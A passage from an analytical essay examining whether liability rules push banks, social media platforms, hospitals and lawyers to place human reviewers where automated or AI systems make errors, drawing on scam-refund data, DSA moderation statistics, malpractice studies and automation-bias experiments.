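One would expect this if liability worked, because the worst banks had the most to pay, but one would expect some of it without any rule. If fraudsters happened to target a bank heavily in 2023, its figures would probably have improved the next year anyway, and a bank with weak controls can copy what others already do. The totals also can't show which checkpoint contributed more to the change, since every stolen pound leaves one bank and enters another.

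Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator went further when it announced the results and called the whole £73 million "due to the policy". The interviews, the timing and the pattern across banks make some effect likely, but they can't establish its size.

The total amount banks refunded barely changed, because they repaid a larger share of losses (65%, up from 54%) but losses fell. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detection and prevention. These figures come from 17 firms. Where a firm couldn't say how much of a cost was due to the policies, Frontier assumed 50% for the low estimate and 80% for the high one.

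### Late claims and displaced fraud

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that the value of APP claims rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, which seems to contradict the evaluation. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance dates a claim by when the bank closed it, while the evaluation dates a scam by when the money moved. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, which means many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule.

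This is a good reason not to judge the rule by the 2025 total, but it doesn't explain the whole rise. When Frontier removed investment scams from UK Finance's figures to check that the two sets of data agreed, claims in the second half of 2025 were still 21% higher than in the second half of 2023. Romance scams also come to light slowly, which may explain some of the remaining increase.

Delay also becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. APP losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Even a claim closed in that period after an 18-month delay would concern a scam from around the time the rule began. The total includes payments the rule doesn't cover, so it doesn't prove that covered scams are rising again. But Frontier's data can't rule that out because they stop in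 September 2025.

UK Finance objects in turn that Frontier's method undercounts slow scams. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. Frontier counted only losses reported within six months, which captured 80% of the value reported for 2023. If the slower scams fell by the same proportion, the annual reduction would be £91 million instead of £73 million. UK Finance says the slower scams are increasing significantly, though it represents the firms that have to pay the refunds.

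Fraudsters may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers were stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the policy, and their value fell slightly after the rule took effect. Scams between accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, most of them small, even though the bank can see both accounts.

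Displacement could cancel most of the benefit. If the slower scams fell as much as the others, and the rule caused the entire rise in international scams, the annual net benefit in millions of pounds is

73 + 18 − 39 − (44 to 56) = −4 to 8.

Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams would have grown without the rule. That is plausible because fraudsters get better AI tools each year, but nobody has measured it.

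Some critics see the rule mainly as a way to repay victims. In Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’*, Silvija Krupena of the consultancy RedCompass Labs said that mandatory reimbursement "has not reduced fraud itself". The evaluation, which appeared after she said this, is evidence against her claim. Her other complaint, that the rule doesn't tackle scams at their source, is harder to answer. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms. The platforms owe nothing under the rule, although they may be the cheapest cost avoider for some scams.

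### American chip cards

In October 2015, US card networks made a comparable change for counterfeit cards. Until then, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a copy of it in a shop. Afterwards, the shop generally bore the loss if the real card had a chip that the shop's terminal couldn't read. Shops installed new terminals, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply at those that did. Fraud rose in online purchases, which don't use a terminal. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the change can't explain all of that increase.

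Unlike the British rule, the American change let a shop escape liability for counterfeits by installing specified equipment. That was reasonable because chips are hard to copy, so the equipment stopped that kind of fraud. If a rule let a company escape liability for AI errors by adding a human reviewer, nothing would guarantee that the reviewer stopped those errors.

### What carries over to AI review

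Under the British rule, a bank is liable for scam losses whatever procedure it used. An employee's approval of the payment is no defence, so a bank saves money only by stopping scams or recovering the funds. Banks were therefore free to use staff or software, and to put either wherever it would catch the most scams.

Banks still have one defence based on procedure: they can argue that a customer was grossly negligent to ignore a clear warning. A warning can therefore help the bank even if it stops no payments. Banks have rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer was not careful enough, but at one firm the share was over 25%.

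Liability would be harder to apply to AI errors, because many may never be discovered and the harm they cause is often hard to measure. A scam victim usually finds out eventually, and the amount and both banks are on record. Even so, only 51% of victims in a January 2025 survey had tried to get their money back.

The rule also makes banks pay for the scams they miss but not for the legitimate payments they delay, the same imbalance that produces defensive reporting of money laundering. One firm told Frontier it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried that it might stop businesses from paying their staff. The banks gave Frontier no comparable figures on false alarms, so nobody can say how many honest customers had to wait for each scam a bank stopped.

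## Do platforms put moderators where filters fail?

A social media platform can make the same two kinds of mistake as a bank checking payments. It can remove a harmless post or leave a harmful one up. A user whose post is removed usually gets a message and can complain, but a platform that misses a scam or a threat may never find out.

### A post's route through moderation

When someone uploads a post, the platform's filter compares it with known banned files and estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. A typical platform removes posts that score above a threshold, sends borderline ones to a human moderator and publishes the rest. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful removals but causes the filter to miss more posts that break the rules.

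The moderator can correct the filter on the borderline posts in her queue, but at first she doesn't see the posts it removed or published by itself. Some of these reach her later, when other users report a published post or a user appeals the removal of their own.

Appeals therefore mostly reveal wrongful removals, while reports reveal violations that filters missed. Both depend on someone caring enough to act, and members of an extremist group are unlikely to report one another. To find violations that nobody reports, staff have to check a random sample of published posts, which is slow because violations are rare.

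### Copyright notices

American copyright law gives platforms a reason to remove posts when in doubt. Under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform has a safe harbour from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a copyright holder sends a notice. The user can reply with a counter-notice, but the post then stays down for at least ten days.

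A platform that wrongly leaves a post up risks damages of up to $150,000 per work, while a user whose post is wrongly taken down has little chance of winning a lawsuit. If a wrongful removal costs the platform $10 in goodwill and losing a lawsuit costs it the maximum award for one work, removing the post is cheaper whenever the chance of losing a lawsuit over it is above one in 15,000.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Most of the services said they removed material when unsure about a claim, to avoid liability. Four removed everything they received a notice about. One service with a careful review board described rejecting a notice as "betting the company".

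The researchers also checked a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of which concerned Google's web search. All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the material didn't match the work it allegedly infringed. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests in that sample, all of them probably invalid. Among the remaining requests, about 36% were questionable.

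The "questionable" category includes requests where the user might have had a fair use defence, so a questionable request wasn't necessarily wrong. The figures describe requests, not what Google did with them, and are more than a decade old. Google helped fund the research, although Urban and colleagues report that it had no say in the methods or results.

Most of the services interviewed still received few enough notices for people to review them. Several gave extra scrutiny to notices from first-time or occasional senders, whom they considered most likely to make mistakes. Services that received huge numbers of automated notices processed the vast majority without substantial human review. Yet the automated requests in the sample were questionable nearly as often as those sent to image search, mostly by small senders. Volume seems to explain this gap in review better than liability does,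 because a service that gets millions of requests can't read them all. Liability better explains why reviewers usually comply with the doubtful notices they do read.

Appeals did little to correct these mistakes. The services said that users rarely sent counter-notices, and the researchers found none in their samples.

### Germany's fines for leaving posts up

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which EU rules have since replaced, required large platforms to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours of a complaint (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). Platforms that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish reports twice a year. A platform that systematically failed to deal with complaints could be fined up to €50 million, but the law had no matching penalty for deleting lawful posts. Critics predicted that platforms would delete almost anything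 users complained about.

The early reports didn't support the concern that platforms would delete too much. According to *Germany's NetzDG*, the three biggest platforms removed between 10.8% (Twitter) and 21.2% (Facebook) of reported content. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, noted that members of the governing parties saw no evidence of excessive deletion in these figures.

Even when a platform removes few of the posts reported to it, many of those removals can be wrongful. If only 5% of the posts reported to Twitter were illegal, more than half of its removals would have been unnecessary. Facebook's figure is also incomplete because the company made the legal complaint form hard to use and deleted vast amounts of content under its own rules instead.

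The main evidence for excessive deletion comes from a later study of deleted comments on 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of deleted YouTube comments were legal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*. The researchers suggest that fear of fines may have made platforms too cautious.

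But a comment can be legal and still break a platform's rules, as most spam does. In every country and on both platforms, at least 87.5% of the deleted comments were legal, so the German law can't explain most of those deletions. To show that the platforms deleted too many legal comments, the study would also need to show how many they left up.

Platforms also left illegal material online despite the threat of fines. In February 2020, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, reported videos to YouTube that it considered clearly illegal, and YouTube blocked or deleted only 35% of them. The group chose the videos and judged their legality itself, so YouTube might dispute the percentage. But YouTube blocked some videos and left up others with identical content, so one of the two decisions was probably wrong.

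### American platforms can choose

American platforms have little liability for what their users post, except under copyright and federal criminal law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from most lawsuits over those posts, and from liability for removing posts in good faith. They can therefore largely decide what to look for and who does the reviewing.

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used this freedom to move one of its checkpoints. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, it limited its automatic filters to serious violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and stopped reviewing lesser ones unless a user reported them. Meta said it wanted fewer mistakes, while many commentators thought it was trying to please the incoming Trump administration. Neither explanation involves a change in liability,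 so this case counts against the strong version of the placement claim.

### Europe puts a person at the appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a platform use software to make the first decision about a post, but the platform must tell the user the reasons for any restriction. Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't make that decision by automated means alone. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

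This right covers decisions made under a platform's own rules as well as those based on law. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A platform that breaches the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and it can breach the rules on complaints even if it leaves nothing illegal online.

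Appeals are a sensible place for a reviewer meant to catch wrongful removals, because the user can explain what the filter misunderstood and there are far fewer appeals than removals. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, or about 226,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, about 235 people working eight hours a day could read them all. But like the laws on insurance refusals, Article 20 doesn't set a minimum time for each case, so a moderator may do little more than approve the software's answer.

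If the platform rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the user go to an independent dispute settlement body. Its decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that internal review leaves some errors uncorrected, but it doesn't show how many, because these disputes are a tiny, self-selected fraction of all complaints.

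### How accurate platforms say their filters are

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a standard format cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures for eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

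*Accuracy* is the share of the system's decisions that were right. *Precision* is the share of the posts it acted on that broke a rule. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught, and is equivalent to a human reviewer's detection rate.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
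| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's seemingly contradictory figures can be consistent, because a filter can be almost perfectly accurate and still miss about half of the posts that break a rule. Suppose 100 of a million posts break a rule, and the filter removes 52 of them and wrongly removes two others. It has made 50 mistakes in a million decisions (48 missed posts and two wrong removals), so its accuracy is 99.995%.

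On these figures, misses are a much bigger problem than wrongful removals for Facebook's filter, and moderators who handle appeals against removals will never see those misses. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have counted something unusual. It reported recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

The platforms calculated these numbers themselves, and the law doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that a platform could define it as the share of decisions it didn't reverse on appeal. It could then improve its score by rejecting more appeals. Having experts recheck a random sample would give a more informative figure but cost more. All three work at Meta, so they know the practice from inside but have an interest in how regulators judge it.

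It is even harder to find out how often a person was involved. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements about individual decisions to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked most of its decisions as fully automated, and X marked almost none, although X often acted nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube reported almost 30 million removals and other actions on its own initiative under its content rules, while the database contained about 170,000.

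### Why a 30% reversal rate isn't a 30% error rate

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or nearly 50 million. That rate covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't an error rate for all decisions. At their late-2025 pace, the eight platforms would have made about 2.5 billion decisions in two years, and 50 million reversals would be about 2% of those. This estimate is rough because the database has gaps and the appeals cover other platforms too.

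The true error rate could be well above 2%, since many people don't appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts. It is probably below 30%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as with insurance refusals. The appeals data don't show where between those figures it lies.

Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can still be useful as a minimum count of wrong removals. In their example, a platform aims to have no more than 3% of its removals be wrong. It removes a million posts, then reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, using the same evidence and rules. By its own judgment, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so it has missed its target. This holds even if the people who appealed weren't typical, because any further errors would only raise the total. The conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were unjustified, for example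 because the platform restored posts as a goodwill gesture.

User reports put a similar limit on recall. Suppose the same platform later removes another 140,000 posts after users report them, and confirms that its filter should have caught them. Even if all the original million removals were correct, the filter caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%.

Neither calculation can show that a platform is doing well. A platform with few reversals may make few mistakes, or it may discourage appeals or reject good ones. If the moderators who hear appeals misread a rule the same way the filter does, the mistake won't appear in the count. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to commit to a target in advance, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare the reversals with.

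### When it matters that an employee looked

American law on searches gives platforms a reason to have a person look at a file even when the filter is almost certainly right. Platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. They often find it by hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of files that people have already identified as illegal.

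The US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files, but this doesn't apply to a company acting on its own. Under the *private search* rule, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they don't go beyond it. If an employee viewed the file before the platform reported it, an officer can usually view it without a warrant. If only software matched the file's fingerprint, the officer may learn something by opening it that nobody at the company had seen.

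Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a software match alone lets investigators open a file without a warrant. In 2020, the Sixth Circuit held that an officer could open files that Google's software had matched, because the match made their contents virtually certain. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that no Google employee had viewed.

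A platform that wants the police to be able to act quickly everywhere therefore has a reason to make an employee view each file first. Here the law clearly affects where human review happens, but not through liability, since the platform doesn't pay damages if the police need a warrant. It is also a poor use of reviewers if the aim is to catch errors, because an exact match to a known file is among the most reliable results a filter can produce, and the employee has to look at deeply distressing material to confirm it. A reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake when software flags an image that nobody has classified before.

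### Fewer moderators

Large platforms have since handed much more of the work to AI. In May 2025, Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside companies such as Accenture for moderation, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

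*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing about half of Meta's content review by June. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, describes the 90% more narrowly, as the share of human review requests that Meta wants AI to handle for some types of content by the end of the year. The *Financial Times* said Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost was the reason and cites quality instead.

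TikTok has made similar cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August that layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers. They were also moving some of the work elsewhere, so not every lost job went to AI. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that dismissed moderators were fighting the decision.

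Meta's own tests suggest that the change reduces errors. Meta (2026) said that its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In one case, the AI detected an account takeover by combining three signs that would each have looked harmless to a reviewer: a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta told the *Financial Times* that, across its content policies, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations.

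These are large improvements if they hold up, and a good language model could plausibly do better than a tired moderator who has seconds for each post. But Meta had an interest in the result, and it didn't explain in its announcement who decided which answers were right. According to The Decoder, the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. If Meta also used such decisions to score the tests, the tests couldn't reveal mistakes the models had learned from people. One employee said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a rapid change needed more oversight.

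Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item "unless human review or oversight is required by law". This statement supports the placement claim, but they offer no data for it, and it goes further than Meta's public figures. Meta says people will keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Human involvement matters legally in both cases, because of the DSA's rule on complaints and the American rule on searches. But Meta's stated reason is the high stakes, which would justify using people here even without these rules.

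People also check the AI's work by sampling. But Agarwal and colleagues say that platforms typically measure precision, using a random sample of posts that their systems acted on. That sample excludes the posts that the filters missed. By Facebook's own figures, those posts are nearly half of all violations on its platform.

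## Does heavier liability make organisations catch more errors?

Liability can become heavier in two ways. The law can raise the amount someone expects to pay, for example by letting juries award more for pain and suffering, or it can change who has to pay and for what conduct. British banks faced the second kind of change when they had to refund scam victims regardless of what checks they had run. In the worked example, doubling every award did not move the reviewer, but removing the defence did. American medicine offers a rough test of that result, because states have changed both the size of malpractice awards and the rules for winning them.

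### Larger payouts in medicine

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals give better care when they face more malpractice risk. Measures of that risk included insurance premiums, the number and size of paid claims, and state laws restricting lawsuits. Some studies looked at several outcomes, so the rows add up to more than 37.

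| Outcome | Studies | Some evidence of a link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Most of the links were weak or appeared only in some of a study's analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, wasn't associated with better care.

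None of these outcomes measures the share of errors caught. Suppose preventable mistakes cause 5% of hospital deaths, and heavier liability leads hospitals to catch a fifth of those mistakes in time. Total deaths would fall by only 1%, which a study could easily miss. Safety indicators and complications after surgery are closer to what a reviewer might catch. For those outcomes, Mello and colleagues found limited evidence of a link with liability in two of six studies.

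In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial printed alongside the review, Sage and Underhill call the review's answer convincing but raise several objections to the underlying research. One is that pooling subtle legal reforms with measures such as claims and premiums may have biased the result towards no effect. Some states, for instance, let defendants pay certain awards in instalments instead of a lump sum. Few doctors would know about such a change, let alone practise differently because of it.

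Poor care may also raise the measured risk of liability. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of risk included the frequency of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance. Careless doctors probably attract more claims, so they could have both high premiums and poor results even if the fear of lawsuits made every doctor more careful. The two effects would partly cancel out in the data. Sage and Underhill add that many negligently injured patients never sue, while some patients sue without good grounds. If lawsuits seem random to doctors, larger awards give them little reason to take more care.

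A newer review, Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), addresses part of the pooling problem by examining each type of reform separately. It covers more than 100 pieces of evidence. The most studied reform is a cap on "non-economic" damages, such as those for pain and suffering. The review found that these caps reduced malpractice risk but generally didn't make patients' outcomes worse. Exceptions include one study that found more deaths from medical or surgical complications after states adopted caps, and another that found more non-fatal safety incidents. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that many of the studies finding no effect may have been too imprecise to detect one.

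The military provides a more extreme test, because active-duty patients treated on American bases can't sue for malpractice. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber found fewer diagnostic procedures and lower inpatient spending where doctors had this immunity. In a separate study of births, immunity had no detectable effect on the health outcomes they measured. Doctors evidently respond to liability, but much of their response may be extra tests, which look careful in a medical record and don't always help the patient.

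### A higher standard

Results look better when a state changes the standard of care itself. Many states used to judge doctors against local doctors' customary practice. If local doctors routinely skipped a useful precaution, a doctor who skipped it too had a good defence. Between 1980 and 1998, 14 states switched to a national standard, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014).

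Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena compared hospital deaths, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth before and after these changes. All the measures improved after the switch in states where quality had been low, but they didn't change noticeably in states where it had already been high. Caps on damages had no substantial effect.

The published version, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016), is more cautious, saying only that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard for doctors. It found no evidence that quality fell where the law lowered the standard. This would be surprising if doctors did only what the law required, but hospitals may tend to keep better routines once they have learned them.

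It is also unclear how the change reached doctors, most of whom don't follow the details of malpractice law. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* discusses an earlier study by Frakes, in which treatment patterns shifted after states adopted a national standard. The post's author had expected little or no effect, and notes that the study didn't find an effect on patients' outcomes. Hospital lawyers and insurers may have passed the new standard on through policies and training, without individual doctors needing to know that the law had changed.

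This evidence favours changing what liability attaches to, but it doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of greater liability, because a doctor who falls below a new, higher standard also expects to pay more. Only 14 states changed their rule, mostly in the 1980s, so other improvements in the weaker states could explain some of the gain.

Evidence from a different reform supports the same conclusion. Under *joint and several liability*, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants, so a careless doctor may leave a richer hospital to pay. Some states have limited this by tying what each defendant owes more closely to its share of the fault. In Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, six results on the quality of obstetric care showed an improvement after such limits, three showed no effect, and none showed harm. One plausible reason is that the limits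 shifted more of the cost to whoever could have prevented the injury.

### Answering for accuracy

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people correct a machine more often when they know they must justify their work. *Check the box!* defines *accountability* as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. It is milder than liability, because nobody has to pay damages.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, illustrates the basic problem with a computer task that resembled flying. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, so they could check the aid against the gauges on the same screen.

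The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with about 84 for students without it.

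Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task in their 2000 experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias*. They held different groups accountable for overall performance, accurate decisions, fast responses or tracking the target well, and held one group accountable for nothing. Those accountable for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias, but accountability for speed or tracking didn't help. Cigna's monthly scorecard counted the cases each doctor had cleared, which is much closer to accountability for speed than for accuracy.

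The result didn't carry over easily to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In both groups, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Making hospital staff feel accountable is also much harder than telling them they are.

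There is little other research of this kind. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, one of them by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Nobody knew how long the effect lasts. Wilkins's own experiment, with 40 people, suggested that expecting an interview changes how people cooperate with an automated partner, but it didn't measure whether they caught the partner's errors.

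Wilkins also cites a review of accountability between people, which found that accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, but don't know to whom. A reviewer who fears a lawsuit knows in advance that she may have to answer for her decision. But if she expects jurors to ask why she overruled the AI, she also knows whom she will answer to, and she may then defer to the AI instead of thinking harder.

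Nobody seems to have repeated the accountability experiment exactly with a current chatbot. The closest study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult an AI, which was accurate on some questions and faulty on others. Whether the AI was accurate or faulty made a difference to their own accuracy equivalent to the gap between getting 70% and 30% of the questions right.

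In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and found out after each question whether they had been right. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they were far more likely to override the AI when it was wrong. But Shaw and Nave report that faulty advice still made these participants less accurate. The experiment combined money and feedback, so we can't tell from it how much the money would have achieved alone. Liability rarely comes with such feedback, since a malpractice claim may arrive years after the decision and most errors never lead to one.

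Comparisons between studies also suggest that having something at stake matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine with it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias. A lack of expertise could explain it just as well. In the experiments on medical AI, however, radiologists and physicians often followed bad advice even in their own specialty.

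Making errors easier to correct may achieve as much as raising the penalty for missing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. A firm could remove that effort by redesigning the screen, with no change in the law.

### Anaesthesia and the closed claims

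Anaesthesia is the best example of liability helping a profession find its errors. A patient under anaesthetic who stops getting oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists often had to rely on skin colour, chest movement, pulse and blood pressure to tell whether this was happening, and some of these signs change only when the patient is already in danger.

At Harvard's teaching hospitals, anaesthetists were about 3% of insured doctors but accounted for about 12% of malpractice payouts. A committee studied the accidents, and in 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the following year. It later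 added to its standards the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and so reveals a misplaced breathing tube.

The Society also began collecting *closed claims*, the files of malpractice cases that insurers had finished handling. A hospital can learn little from one lawsuit, but over a thousand can reveal a pattern. John Tinker and colleagues (1989) examined 1,097 claims and judged that additional monitoring could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries. They thought a pulse oximeter and a capnograph together would have been enough in 93% of those preventable cases. They knew how each case had ended, which makes an injury look easier to prevent than it was. But anaesthetists still learned from the files that patients were being harmed by breathing problems nobody had noticed in time.

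Deaths and insurance premiums both fell over the following years. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* put deaths from anaesthesia at one in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s and about one in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002, estimating about one death in 13,000 at the hospitals he studied. Definitions of an anaesthesia death vary, because many patients who die after surgery were very ill beforehand.

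The new monitoring standards probably explain only part of the improvement. At the Harvard hospitals, John Eichhorn (1989) counted ten serious anaesthetic accidents among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one among 244,000 afterwards. The old rate would have produced about three accidents in the second group, so the drop could be due to chance. Frederick Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000. The fall began before the new monitors were in general use and seemed unrelated to their spread. Better drugs, training and equipment were arriving over the same period. Premiums are an even weaker measure, since they also depend on court awards and insurers' investments.

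In a Danish trial, Jakob Møller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff diagnosed low oxygen about twenty times as often in patients with the device (7.9% against 0.4%), but the trial found no significant difference in deaths or in complications overall. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of that size would include only about two such deaths, far too few to show a benefit. It is reasonable to believe that the oximeter saved lives, but nobody has established how many.

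Lawsuits weren't the only pressure on anaesthetists. A 1982 television documentary had alarmed the public about anaesthetic accidents, and researchers were already studying near misses. Liability gave the insurers a reason to look into accidents and produced files that anyone could search for patterns. The remedy was an instrument that gave the anaesthetist new evidence in time to act, which a second signature on the chart, though much cheaper, would not have done.

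### A second nurse

Many hospitals rely on a second signature when nurses give medicines to children. One nurse prepares the dose, and another must confirm the drug, the amount and the patient. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Australia, then compared what they saw with the patients' records.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses carried out some form of complete double check for 93.5% of them, so an inspector would have found excellent compliance. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had "primed" the second, for example by telling her the dose she was about to confirm. Doses that got the required check were about as likely to contain an error as those that didn't. The odds of an error with the check could be anywhere from 35% lower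 to 21% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible.

Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. When the hospital left the decision to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses may have asked a colleague when something looked doubtful, which gave the colleague a real question to answer. But the study was observational, and nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful in general.

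Skitka's group found a similar result in the laboratory, where pairs of people monitoring an automated system missed as many of its errors as people working alone. *Check the box!* describes one possible cause, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with a colleague or a machine. Westbrook's study tested a hospital policy, not a change in liability, so it is evidence for assessing the claim about detection but doesn't show why the hospital had the policy.

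### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have a strong incentive to check what an AI writes for them, and they can do so easily. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, but a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. She can therefore be punished if she made no such inquiry, and her signature gives her no defence.

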